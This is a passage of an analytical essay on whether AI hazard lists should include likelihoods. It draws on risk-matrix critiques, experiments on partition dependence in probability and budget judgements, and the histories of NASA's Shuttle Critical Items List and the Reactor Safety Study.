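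*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than chance. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out the simplest case. Frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A hazard is rated high if it is high on both scales, medium if it is high on only one, and low if it is low on both.

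Now suppose that more severe hazards are always rarer, so that frequency and severity add up to 0.75.

| Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |

Both medium hazards have a smaller expected loss than both low ones. The same is true all along the line, where expected loss is below 0.125 for every medium hazard and at least 0.125 for every low one. This happens because two numbers with a fixed sum have the greatest product when they are equal, but a hazard here is rated medium for being high on one scale. A funder choosing between a medium and a low hazard would always be wrong if they followed the matrix, but would be right half the time if they tossed a coin.

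The matrix reverses the ranking of the hazards if their frequency and severity add up to between 0.5 and 1. If the sum is more than 1, the matrix ranks them correctly, even though the severe ones are still rarer.

Cox also gave an example with fuel leaks, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. An assessor using the military matrix would probably rate the small leak medium and the large one high. But the small leak adds up to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one. (This assumes that only the total matters. If 10 pounds at once could start a fire and an ounce could not, the matrix might be right.)

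Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put them in a sensible order. Every infection rated medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection rated low. They found reversals only after adding four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. Poor resolution was a more practical problem, because the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

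Cox's result is therefore a good reason to distrust broad categories, but not likelihoods as such. Anyone who knows enough to fill in the table above can multiply the two numbers and get the right order. But if the severe hazards in a group are rarer, an assessor who has only words such as "unlikely" and "severe" may do better to leave the list unranked than to turn those words into ratings.

### Identifying hazards as a separate job

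Defenders of unweighted lists can also reply that the lists are meant to identify hazards, not rank them. Someone has to identify a hazard before anyone can estimate its likelihood, and different people may be good at each task.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has concentrated on identifying cancer hazards since the 1970s. Its panels review whether substances and activities can cause cancer and group them by the strength of the evidence. Group 1 is for things that cause cancer in humans, 2A for those that probably do, 2B for those that possibly do, and 3 for those the panel can't classify. The groups don't reflect how many cancers something causes, or at what dose.

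In 2015 an IARC panel put processed meat in Group 1, which also contains tobacco smoking. The evidence was strong for both, but IARC cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco.

Boobis and colleagues (2016) called such schemes outmoded and objected that a single category can include both processed meat and mustard gas, which differ enormously in potency. In their view, the results include health scares, the loss of useful products and public money spent on unnecessary research. People have the same worry about unnecessary research with AI hazard lists, but Boobis and colleagues described this consequence without measuring how much money was wasted.

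Pearce and colleagues (2015) had defended IARC a year earlier, mainly against charges that its panels were biased and accepted weak studies. They argued that its evaluations gave governments a sound scientific basis for protecting public health. On this view, it is useful for a panel to establish that something causes cancer, and regulators can then study doses and exposure. In 2019 IARC retitled its report series from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards", which is more accurate.

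Leaving likelihoods out of a hazard list works if somebody assesses them later, as chemicals regulators often do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most work on catastrophic AI risks is still qualitative and therefore hard to use for setting priorities. A funder with an AI hazard list may have no later assessment to consult.

IARC's groups also show how strong the evidence is for each hazard, which a plain list does not. The compilers of an AI list could similarly mark whether each hazard has harmed someone, has appeared only in tests or is supported so far only by argument, without estimating any probabilities. These labels would help funders see which claims need better evidence, provided that they didn't mistake strong evidence for a large risk.

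### New harms and slow harms

An organisation that screens hazards by likelihood early may discard the ones it understands least. Leveson describes several ways this can happen. People tend to assume an event is improbable if they can't easily imagine what would cause it. They often stop looking for causes after finding one, even an unconvincing one. They also judge sudden, dramatic changes to be more probable than gradual ones.

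Carlucci and colleagues describe a gradual change that would be easy to miss. A company grants its coding agents one exception after another, engineers remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. An assessor would have no single event to count. If the damage takes ten years to build up, and a register records the probability of harm in the next twelve months, that figure could be close to zero every year until the last.

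Incident records don't solve this problem. Ziosi and colleagues point out that databases built from voluntary reports may favour the incidents that got the most publicity, and can't include kinds of incident that haven't happened yet. Researchers therefore can't tell from a count of zero whether a hazard is impossible or just new.

This is a good argument against deleting entries because of an early estimate, but it doesn't rule out making the estimate. A compiler can keep every hazard on the list, give the poorly understood ones a wide range of likelihoods, and state the period each estimate covers.

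### Alternatives to a single probability

Some of these objections apply only to single figures, so a compiler could avoid them by giving an upper bound instead. If an AI agent completes 30,000 tasks without a particular failure, a standard statistical rule gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3 divided by 30,000, or one in 10,000. This assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that adapts nuclear and aerospace risk assessment to AI. It gives bands of risk, with the assumptions written down, instead of the traditional single probability.

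In severity-first screening, the funder sets likelihood aside at the start and first examines the hazards that could cause intolerable harm. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to treaties that prohibit chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright. It keeps rare catastrophes from being overlooked because of an early low estimate of their likelihood. But almost any hazard can lead to catastrophe if the imagined chain of events is long enough, and Leveson warns that worst-case thinking gives every event a high severity. The funder then has to judge which scenarios are plausible, and that requires a rough judgement of likelihood.

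Leveson replaces likelihood with the strength of the available controls. Her example scale gives the best score to causes that designers can eliminate, followed by those they can reduce, those they can only detect and deal with, and those that can be controlled only through training and procedures. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, builds a new risk matrix on the same principle. The scale is easier to apply to a new system than a failure rate, but a hazard with weak controls can still be very rare, so the scale may help a research funder more in finding where better controls are missing than in predicting which harms will happen.

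Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. A funder can divide a budget the same way. Suppose hazard X has a probability of 2%, and the probability of hazard Y could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Each would cause a loss of 1,000. The funder has three units of effort to allocate, and effort works as in the five-hazard model.

A funder who relies on the lowest estimate of Y's probability, 0.1%, spends almost everything on X and has an expected loss of about 101 if the highest estimate, 10%, is correct. Spending 1.7 units on Y and 1.3 on X gives an expected loss of about 5.7 at 0.1% and 23.6 at 10%. The lowest possible losses are 2.0 and 20.0, so this plan is never more than about 3.7 worse than the best, and the funder can choose it without deciding which probability is more likely.

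The allocation still depends on the ends of the range. If the funder had set Y's upper limit at 1%, it would have given Y only 0.7 units under the same rule, and an expected loss of about 50 would have remained if Y's true probability was 10%.

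## Experiments on people who work from lists

The funder in the five-hazard model splits the budget equally because the list gives no reason to favor any hazard. Real funders already know something about the hazards, so the form of the list might make little difference to them. Psychologists have been testing how much a list's form matters since the 1970s, mostly with lists unrelated to AI.

### Missing branches

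In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed students a fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus a line for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came under each heading.

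Other students got a tree with three branches removed, and the instructions warned them that the list was probably incomplete. Since the removed causes still stop cars from starting, their share should have moved to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how much of that share moved, for students and for professional mechanics.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
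|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave most of the removed branches' share to the causes still listed. With the starting, ignition and mischief branches gone, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second experiment produced the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

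The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics gave "other" about half of what it should have had, while students who saw a tree with the same branches missing gave it less than a third. The comparison is rough because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still didn't adjust fully.

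This is a good argument for making AI hazard lists longer. It also suggests that people, even experts who know the list is incomplete, will usually assign too low a likelihood to the "other" line that Kaplan and Garrick proposed for reactor studies.

### Unpacking a category

Splitting an entry has the opposite effect to removing one. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event behind it, so that two descriptions of one event can get two probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

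P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "misuse of AI" has a support of 2 and everything else that could go wrong has a support of 6. The judged probability of misuse is then 2/8, or 25%. If the list names fraud, cyberattacks and weapons instead, each brings its own examples to mind, and their support might add up to 3. The judged probability of misuse is now 3/9, or 33%, although only the description has changed. Unpacking the alternatives has the reverse effect. If more detail raises their support from 6 to 10, the judged probability of the single entry "misuse" falls to 2/12, or 17%.

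Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which slightly favours asking how many times in 1,000 something will happen.

The theory also predicts that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, so the formula is at best an approximation.

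Being reminded of examples may not be the whole explanation, either. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked people which business school would come top of the next *Business Week* ranking. People did not assign a higher probability to "a school other than Wharton" when it was reworded as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton", but they assigned more in total when each of those schools had a separate line. Everyone presumably already knew that Harvard had a business school, so the separate lines must have done something other than remind people of it.

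### The pull of equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every possibility on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. With five possibilities, they start from 20% each. Their answers therefore depend on how somebody has divided up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence.

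The participants in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) included members of the Decision Analysis Society, academics and practitioners who study decision analysis. They assigned probabilities to five ranges for the society's size in five years. One version of the form had only one range above 1,000 members, and the median probability of exceeding 1,000 was 12%. The other version had four ranges above 1,000, and the probabilities for those four came to 27%.

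Fox and Clemen also asked MBA students where two share indexes would close at the end of the year. The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index (their median rating of their own knowledge was 0 out of 10). They gave "4,000 or below" a 25% chance when it was one of four ranges and 75% when it was split into three of the four, which is exactly what dividing the probability equally among the ranges would give. They knew more about the NASDAQ, at 7 out of 10, and their corresponding answers were 25% and 50%.

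It is possible to estimate from these figures how strong the pull was. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, treat an expert's answer as a weighted average of the expert's real belief, the pull of the partition and the influence of earlier answers. Leaving out the earlier answers, the simplest version is

answer = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief.

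An equal split across the listed categories would have given "more than 1,000" 20% on one of the decision analysts' forms and 80% on the other. The analysts' answers of 12% and 27% fit a weight w of 0.25 on the equal split and a belief of about 9%. For the students, w is 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 1 for Jakarta.

If a funder's budget drifted towards equal shares to the same degree, the expected loss in the five-hazard model would rise from its minimum of 19.6 to about 23 with a weight of 0.25, about 29 with a weight of 0.5, and 52 with a weight of 1. Well-informed people might therefore lose little by working from a list, while people who know nothing about the hazards would incur the full loss calculated in the model. These weights are only a rough guide because they come from two experiments on probabilities, not budgets.

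An analyst could also use this arithmetic to correct for the effect of the partition. They would ask the same question with two different partitions, solve for the belief, as with the 9% above, and use that instead of either answer. This requires comparable people to answer both versions, and it assumes that the partition doesn't change their beliefs.

### Dividing a budget

A probability written on a form may never affect a grant, so experiments in which people divided money are closer to a funder's job. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports several. In one, graduate students divided a university's financial aid among six family income brackets. One group saw five brackets up to $75,000 and one above it, while another saw one up to $75,000 and five above it. The students read in the instructions that the brackets were arbitrary.

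Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated this with 121 people at Wesleyan University. They found the same effect, even though students there had been arguing about financial aid for years and their strong opinions might have protected them from it.

| Share of aid for families earning $75,000 or less | Five brackets below $75,000 | One bracket below $75,000 |
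|---|---|---|
| Equal division among the six brackets | 83% | 17% |
| Original students | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Wesleyan, one set of brackets shown | 94.7% | 49.4% |
| Wesleyan, both sets shown | 93.0% | 51.7% |

In both versions, people used their judgement, giving the most to the poorest bracket and less to each richer one. But moving the dividing lines between brackets still cut the money for families below $75,000 by almost half.

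The last row is from a further experiment in which 98 people saw both sets of brackets side by side and used the last digit of their student number to find out which set to fill in. This made it very clear that the brackets were arbitrary, but it made no detectable difference. A note at the top of a hazard list saying that its categories don't reflect importance would probably not help much either.

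Headings have a similar effect. In another experiment by Fox and colleagues, people divided hypothetical donations among one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund got 21% when all five appeared at the same level and 55% when the local funds appeared under a single heading.

AI taxonomies have headings of this kind. The MIT repository has seven domains and 24 subdomains, six of which fall under the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Dividing a budget equally among the domains would give that one 14%, while dividing it equally among the subdomains would give it 25%. Privacy and security, which has two subdomains, would go from 14% to 8%. No real funder would follow either rule exactly, but one who leaned towards equal division would move money between fields depending on which level of the taxonomy they were looking at.

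Companies may also lean towards equal shares when they divide capital among business units. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, found this tendency both in the records of companies with several units and in experiments with managers. Office politics could partly explain the pattern in the company records, since every division head wants a share, but it can't explain the experimental results.

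### How well the results hold up

*Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) repeated three of Fox and colleagues' experiments online, this time with 607 Americans. In the financial aid task, the gap between the two groups was 2.1 standard deviations, which is still very large but down from 3.5 in the original. In the charity task, it was 0.43, down from 1.34.

The third experiment was about choosing wines. The original had found that the way the wines were grouped had less effect on people with more experience of wine. Li found no sign of this, but that is weak evidence that expertise would fail to protect a funder, because the original had measured expertise by the number of bottles people drank. A reviewer of the replication plan pointed this out in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022).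 The MBA students' answers about the two share indexes are better evidence that knowledge helps.

Some versions of the effect have failed to replicate. Fox and colleagues reported that the way sweets were grouped into bowls affected which ones people took. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues tried to replicate this three times in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (2018). According to Xing and colleagues, the attempts showed no effect, even when the methods closely matched the original ones. In this task, people can simply pick the sweets they like, without having to divide anything up.

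The wording of a question can also suggest a partition, even without a list. University of Chicago students gave a median of 30% when asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. They gave 15%, close to one in seven, when asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday. The first wording seems to make people think of two outcomes, yes and no, and the second of seven days.

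Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested questions like these on 603 Americans. The effect appeared for weather, sport and a job application, though it was mostly weaker than in the original study. It did not appear in a question about share prices, or when people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if IBM's shares rose more than any others in the Dow Jones index that day. In the original study, the wording had raised the proportion who took the bet from 11% to 23%.

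That last failure matters for funders because it is the only one of these wording tests that ended in a decision, and people's stated probabilities can shift without changing what they do. However, Xing and colleagues mention a study in which the layout of a list did affect decisions. Primary care providers read descriptions of patients and chose treatments from a menu. They were less likely to choose an aggressive treatment when the menu grouped the aggressive ones together than when it listed each separately. The experiments give good evidence that lists influence people who must divide a fixed amount among all the entries, and mixed evidence that lists influence other kinds of choice.

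### Likelihoods from memory

Readers of a list without likelihoods have to estimate them some other way, most obviously from memory. Slovic and colleagues describe research in which students and members of the League of Women Voters learned how many Americans died each year in motor accidents, then estimated the yearly deaths from each of 40 causes.

Participants did fairly well at telling the most common causes of death from the rarest, but they greatly underestimated the differences. Heart disease killed about 370,000 times as many people as botulism, while their estimates implied a ratio of about 130. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke actually killed 11 times as many. A funder with estimates like these would rank hazards in roughly the right order but divide the money too evenly among them.

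The errors matched patterns in news coverage. Two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Even among causes with the same true death rate, people gave higher estimates for those the newspapers covered more. Slovic and colleagues add that newspapers may follow their readers' worries as well as cause them.

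People were also confident in their wrong answers. In one experiment, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 in favor of the false claim that homicides were more common than suicides.

Asking for likelihoods doesn't necessarily solve this, because the answers depend on how the question is asked. Fischhoff and MacGregor asked four groups, each in a different way, about the death rates of various illnesses and accidents, then converted all the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected.

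| What people estimated | Influenza | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people affected | 393 | 13,011 |
| Number who died, given the number affected | 6 | 3,666 |
| Number who survived for each death | 26 | 131 |
| Number who survived, given the number who died | 511 | 27,477 |
| *True rate* | *1* | *16,250* |

All four groups rated heart attacks as deadlier than influenza, but the figure for heart attacks varied by a factor of about 200. Someone who adds a likelihood column to a hazard list should therefore use one wording, and be wary of filling the column with numbers from surveys that worded the question differently. Even with a single wording, the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers.

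### Teams that fill in the form, and people who read the grid

FMEA should in principle help with some of these problems, because a team has to work through the whole process rather than rely on whatever comes to mind.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, had two hospital teams separately analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can be toxic at the wrong dose. The teams found mostly different failures and scored them differently, so they ended up with different priorities. The study compared only two teams, but its finding is discouraging because a hospital would normally run the analysis once and act on the result.

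The same researchers later checked the teams' output against other evidence, in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis Outputs* (2012). Neither team had listed failures in which a patient missed a dose, perhaps because these seemed too ordinary to mention, yet staff reported them to the hospital's incident database more often than any other failure. The structured method had not kept the teams from leaving out a common problem, and a likelihood column can't help with a failure that isn't listed. The teams could have found this one in the incident database.

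Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Readers did not always understand a matrix better than the same information in plain text. The categories on a matrix often increase by multiples, so each level of likelihood might be ten times the one below, but labels such as 1, 2, 3 hide this. People understood the matrix better when the labels showed the true size of these steps.

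However, the better designs didn't change which risks people wanted to treat. Participants still preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing its likelihood. The experiments also tested only how people read a matrix already filled in correctly, so they don't test Cox's objection that the categories themselves can put hazards in the wrong order.

### Does extinction crowd out bias?

Critics of existential risk research often claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms, such as discrimination. If that were true, adding speculative catastrophes to a hazard list would draw attention away from the entries on current harms.

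*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, as a source of immediate social problems or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

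This is the most direct of these experiments on AI and attention, and it is evidence against the simple version of the distraction argument. At least over the few minutes of a survey, a person can become more worried about one hazard without becoming less worried about another.

Dividing a budget requires trade-offs, unlike rating concern. The students in the financial aid experiment had to make their percentages add up to 100, so every extra income bracket took money from the others. If they had rated how much each bracket deserved help, they could have rated them all highly. A long list of AI hazards could similarly leave everybody's concern for present harms intact and still reduce the share of money that goes to them. Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't tell us whether this happens, because their participants weren't asked to divide a budget.

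### From students to research funders

The participants were students, online volunteers, mechanics, hospital staff, managers and decision analysts, not AI researchers or grant-makers. There are reasons to expect smaller effects in a real funding round.

Grant-makers don't usually start with an empty table and a list of hazards. They read proposals, and what they can fund depends on who applies. They have weeks instead of minutes, and colleagues who can object. They may also have strong views already, and Fox and colleagues found that people with stronger preferences were less affected by how the options were grouped. (The Wesleyan students who were themselves receiving financial aid were affected as much as the others, so this protection isn't reliable.)

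The list probably matters most earlier, when a funder decides which areas to invite proposals in and how much to set aside for each. The effect has been largest and easiest to repeat in this kind of task, where people divide a fixed sum among named categories. A laboratory does much the same thing when it assigns a fixed number of evaluators to the categories in its own risk policy.

Knowledge should make a difference too, and it varies greatly between AI hazards. A security specialist who has seen hundreds of prompt injection attacks is somewhat like the MBA students estimating the NASDAQ. Nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophic loss of control, so estimates for that entry may be closer to the students' estimates for Jakarta. If so, the drift towards equal shares will be strongest for the hazards with the least evidence. It could give too much funding to a hazard with a tiny true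 probability and too little to one that deserved half the budget.

In an afternoon, a funder could test how much of this applies to its own staff. Half of the programme officers would divide a hypothetical budget among the MIT repository's domains, and the other half would divide it among the subdomains. If the two groups gave system safety about the same total, the funder would not need to worry about the layout of the list.

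## Three fields that added likelihoods to their hazard lists

An experiment can show how people respond to a hazard list over an hour or so. Engineers and security teams have worked from long hazard lists for decades, and people in at least three fields eventually tried to add likelihoods. These histories are weaker evidence than an experiment in one respect, because we can't compare the Space Shuttle programme with an identical one that used a different list. But they involved experts with real budgets, and later events tested some of the experts' predictions.

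### The Shuttle's Critical Items List

NASA applied FMEA to all of the Shuttle's flight hardware but sorted the results by severity alone. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure could cause the loss of the crew or the vehicle, or "1R" if it also had a backup. Criticality 2 meant that a failure could cause the loss of the mission. Parts in these categories went onto the Critical Items List. NASA's policy was not to fly with them, so engineers wrote a "retention rationale" for each one, arguing for keeping it as designed, and managers then waived the policy.

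After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, a committee of outside engineers audited NASA's system for assessing and managing shuttle risk. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) reports that NASA formally treated all Criticality 1 and 1R items as equal, although some were far more likely to fail than others.

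The number of these items rose from 2,369 before the accident to 4,686 by November 1987, although the Shuttle had not become twice as dangerous. NASA had re-examined the whole vehicle and changed its counting rules. Engineers now listed individual components, even identical ones, and included pressure vessels, previously left out. The pumps and turbines of the main engines went from 8 items to 67. A manager who gave every item equal time would therefore have given this machinery more than four times its earlier share, mostly because the counting rules had changed. The same thing happened in the five-hazard model when one hazard appeared as four entries.

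NASA's managers defended equal treatment by pointing out that all these failures were, by definition, equally catastrophic. That argument holds only if the failures are also about equally likely. The committee called it "illogical" to leave probability out of decisions about risk. It also thought equal attention could make the Shuttle less safe, because senior managers would have less time for the failures most likely to destroy it.

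Part of its evidence was that 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred in flight on the Orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle, before the Challenger accident, and none had led to the worst case. If those failures were all alike, the rule for zero counts (3 divided by 56) would put the chance of the worst case at no more than about 5% per failure. They were not, so the figure isn't reliable for any particular part, but it does suggest that the top category had filled up with failures that the crew would usually survive.

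The committee compared this with nuclear power, where analysts typically identify several million sequences of events that could melt a reactor's core. Only 20 to 50 of them contribute much to the risk, and five to ten account for 90% of it. Giving every hazard equal effort is most wasteful when a few hazards account for most of the risk. But the committee could not show that the Shuttle's risk was as concentrated, because nobody had calculated it.

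Although the list formally treated its items as equal, managers did sometimes distinguish between them, for example when deciding what to fix before the next flight. Only a few of the design changes that NASA required after the accident came from re-examining the list. Most dealt with faults engineers already knew about from flights and engineering analysis. The list may have taken up a lot of managers' time without influencing the design much.

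### A listed fault with a poor assessment

The list included the part that destroyed Challenger, a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters where two rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. When engineers wrote its retention rationale in December 1982, they cited successful tests and flights, and 1,076 successful tests of joints on another rocket, the Titan III. They did not discuss the differences between the two designs or mention that O-rings had eroded on the Titan III and on the second Shuttle flight. Nobody updated the rationale as more erosion appeared.

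A likelihood column would not have solved this by itself, since the same engineers could have written down an optimistic number. But other people could have checked that number against experience. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* noted that solid rocket motors of mature design had failed catastrophically about once in 50 firings. With two boosters per flight, that is about one flight in 25. At that rate, the Shuttle would have had a 38% chance of making the 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident, so those successes were weak evidence that its boosters were any safer than average.

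A field that waits for data before estimating likelihoods may never collect the data. Early in the Apollo programme, NASA decided not to use numerical probabilities, apparently because it had too little data. As a result, it employed few statisticians and did not build up the failure records that later estimates would have needed, so it could not easily have produced good estimates in 1986.

In January 1987 the committee asked NASA to rank the critical items by probability. In a letter printed in the National Research Council's *Letter Reports to the Administrator of NASA and NASA Response*, NASA replied that it had evaluated five ranking methods and selected one that relied on words such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The committee objected that "very unlikely" seemed to mean about one in a million in one column of the form and one in a hundred in another.

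It suggested using numbers and gave an invented example. One failure has no backup, happens once in 1,000 missions, and leads to disaster one time in 100, so it destroys one mission in 100,000. Another failure has a backup, so it falls in the less alarming 1R category, but it happens more often and technicians check the backup only every third flight. This second failure destroys about six missions in 10,000, about sixty times as many as the first.

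The committee also tried its method on the O-rings, using data from 23 earlier flights. Erosion was more common in cold weather. At 31°F, the temperature predicted for Challenger's joints, the statistical model gave a 95% chance that the main O-ring in a given joint would erode, with a 90% interval from about 50% to 100%. The chance that gas would also blow past that O-ring was 28%.

The calculation then needed the chance that the second O-ring would fail too, which had never happened. An engineer at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had called the outcome a "jump ball". Assuming that a failed joint destroys the vehicle, the committee's other figures imply that about one launch in five would be lost at that temperature if an eroded second O-ring had an even chance of failing, and about one in 40 if the chance was only 5%. The estimated risk therefore varies by a factor of almost nine depending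 on this one guess. The committee also knew by then which of several thousand items to examine, which NASA's managers had not known.

By the time of the report, NASA had commissioned trial probability studies of two Shuttle systems and planned to judge them by comparing their results with those of the existing FMEA. The committee thought this was a poor test, because a probability study that finds no new faults can still show which known faults matter most. NASA had barely begun to add likelihoods, so the Shuttle is better evidence about the drawbacks of a list without them than about the benefits of adding them.

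### Reactor accidents that nobody thought credible

The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors until 1975, required designers to show that each plant could cope with a list of "design-basis accidents". *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives examples such as a major break in the cooling system and the failure of a main pump. Engineers judged which accidents were credible, and they included a loss of outside electricity but not a meteor strike. The list therefore contained a crude measure of likelihood, since every accident was classed as either credible or not.

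This crude judgement affected research. In 1966 reviewers realised that a molten core in the large reactors then being planned might burn through its steel vessel and break open the containment building. The Commission responded mainly by trying to make emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the Commission also shifted its safety research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, saw no need for research into extreme accidents because a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur".

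The Commission reasonably put prevention first, since preventing a meltdown removes the need to contain one. But it gave up much of its work on one hazard because of a likelihood that nobody had managed to calculate. General Electric, which made reactors, pointed out at the time that the official list overlooked small mishaps that could become serious accidents.

Early attempts to calculate the likelihood didn't help much. In 1957 the Commission polled experts and settled on about one major accident in a million years of reactor operation, though some experts refused to give a number at all. Wellock reports that in the mid-1960s one contractor could only set an upper limit of one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation. Another estimate ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. The Commission's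 staff decided the estimates were useless, and the Commission didn't publish them.

Estimates for a single type of failure varied almost as widely. General Electric put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. The Commission's staff put it at about one in 1,000. One reason for such differences was that a single cause, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, can disable several backups at once, so an analyst who multiplies the backups' failure rates as if they were independent gets far too small a number.

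### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

In 1972 the Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to try again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years, about 60 people and $4 million. The team examined two reactors in detail, one of each main American type.

They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. The team estimated how often each of these basic failures happened and combined the estimates to get the failure probability of each system. They then multiplied the values along each path to estimate how often that accident sequence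 would occur.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed. That sequence would melt the core once in 100,000 years. The team could therefore estimate the likelihood of a core melt even though no reactor of these types had suffered one in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation.

Most of the initial sequences made no physical sense. If a plant has lost all electric power, for instance, its electric pumps cannot start. Removing such sequences reduced the count from 128 to 17 for one type of pipe break, and from about 130,000 to about 650 across the whole study. The team then used probabilities to discard sequences that were much rarer than others with similar releases of radioactivity, which left 78. Six sequences accounted for most of the probability of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor.

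The analysts could therefore do most of the shortening with engineering knowledge alone, but they needed likelihoods to cut the remaining list, which was still too long, to a handful of sequences they could work on.

The results surprised the Commission, which had paid for the study. According to Wellock, its leaders hoped the study would reassure the public, and Rasmussen's rough early estimate had supported the usual figure of one in a million for the chance of a core melt. The finished study put that chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, fifty times higher. It also found that most melts would harm far fewer people than earlier studies had suggested.

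The most useful result was the ranking, which showed that the main contributors were small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, not the huge pipe breaks that had dominated the official list. In the figures for the pressurised-water reactor, small leaks led to a core melt roughly ten times as often as large ones. Safety work had concentrated on large breaks, which were more dramatic but less frequent than small ones.

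### Partial rejection, then Three Mile Island

The study had serious faults. Its summary compared reactor accidents with air crashes and meteor strikes as if all these risks were equally well known. Congress was concerned that this was misleading. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator in 1975, appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work.

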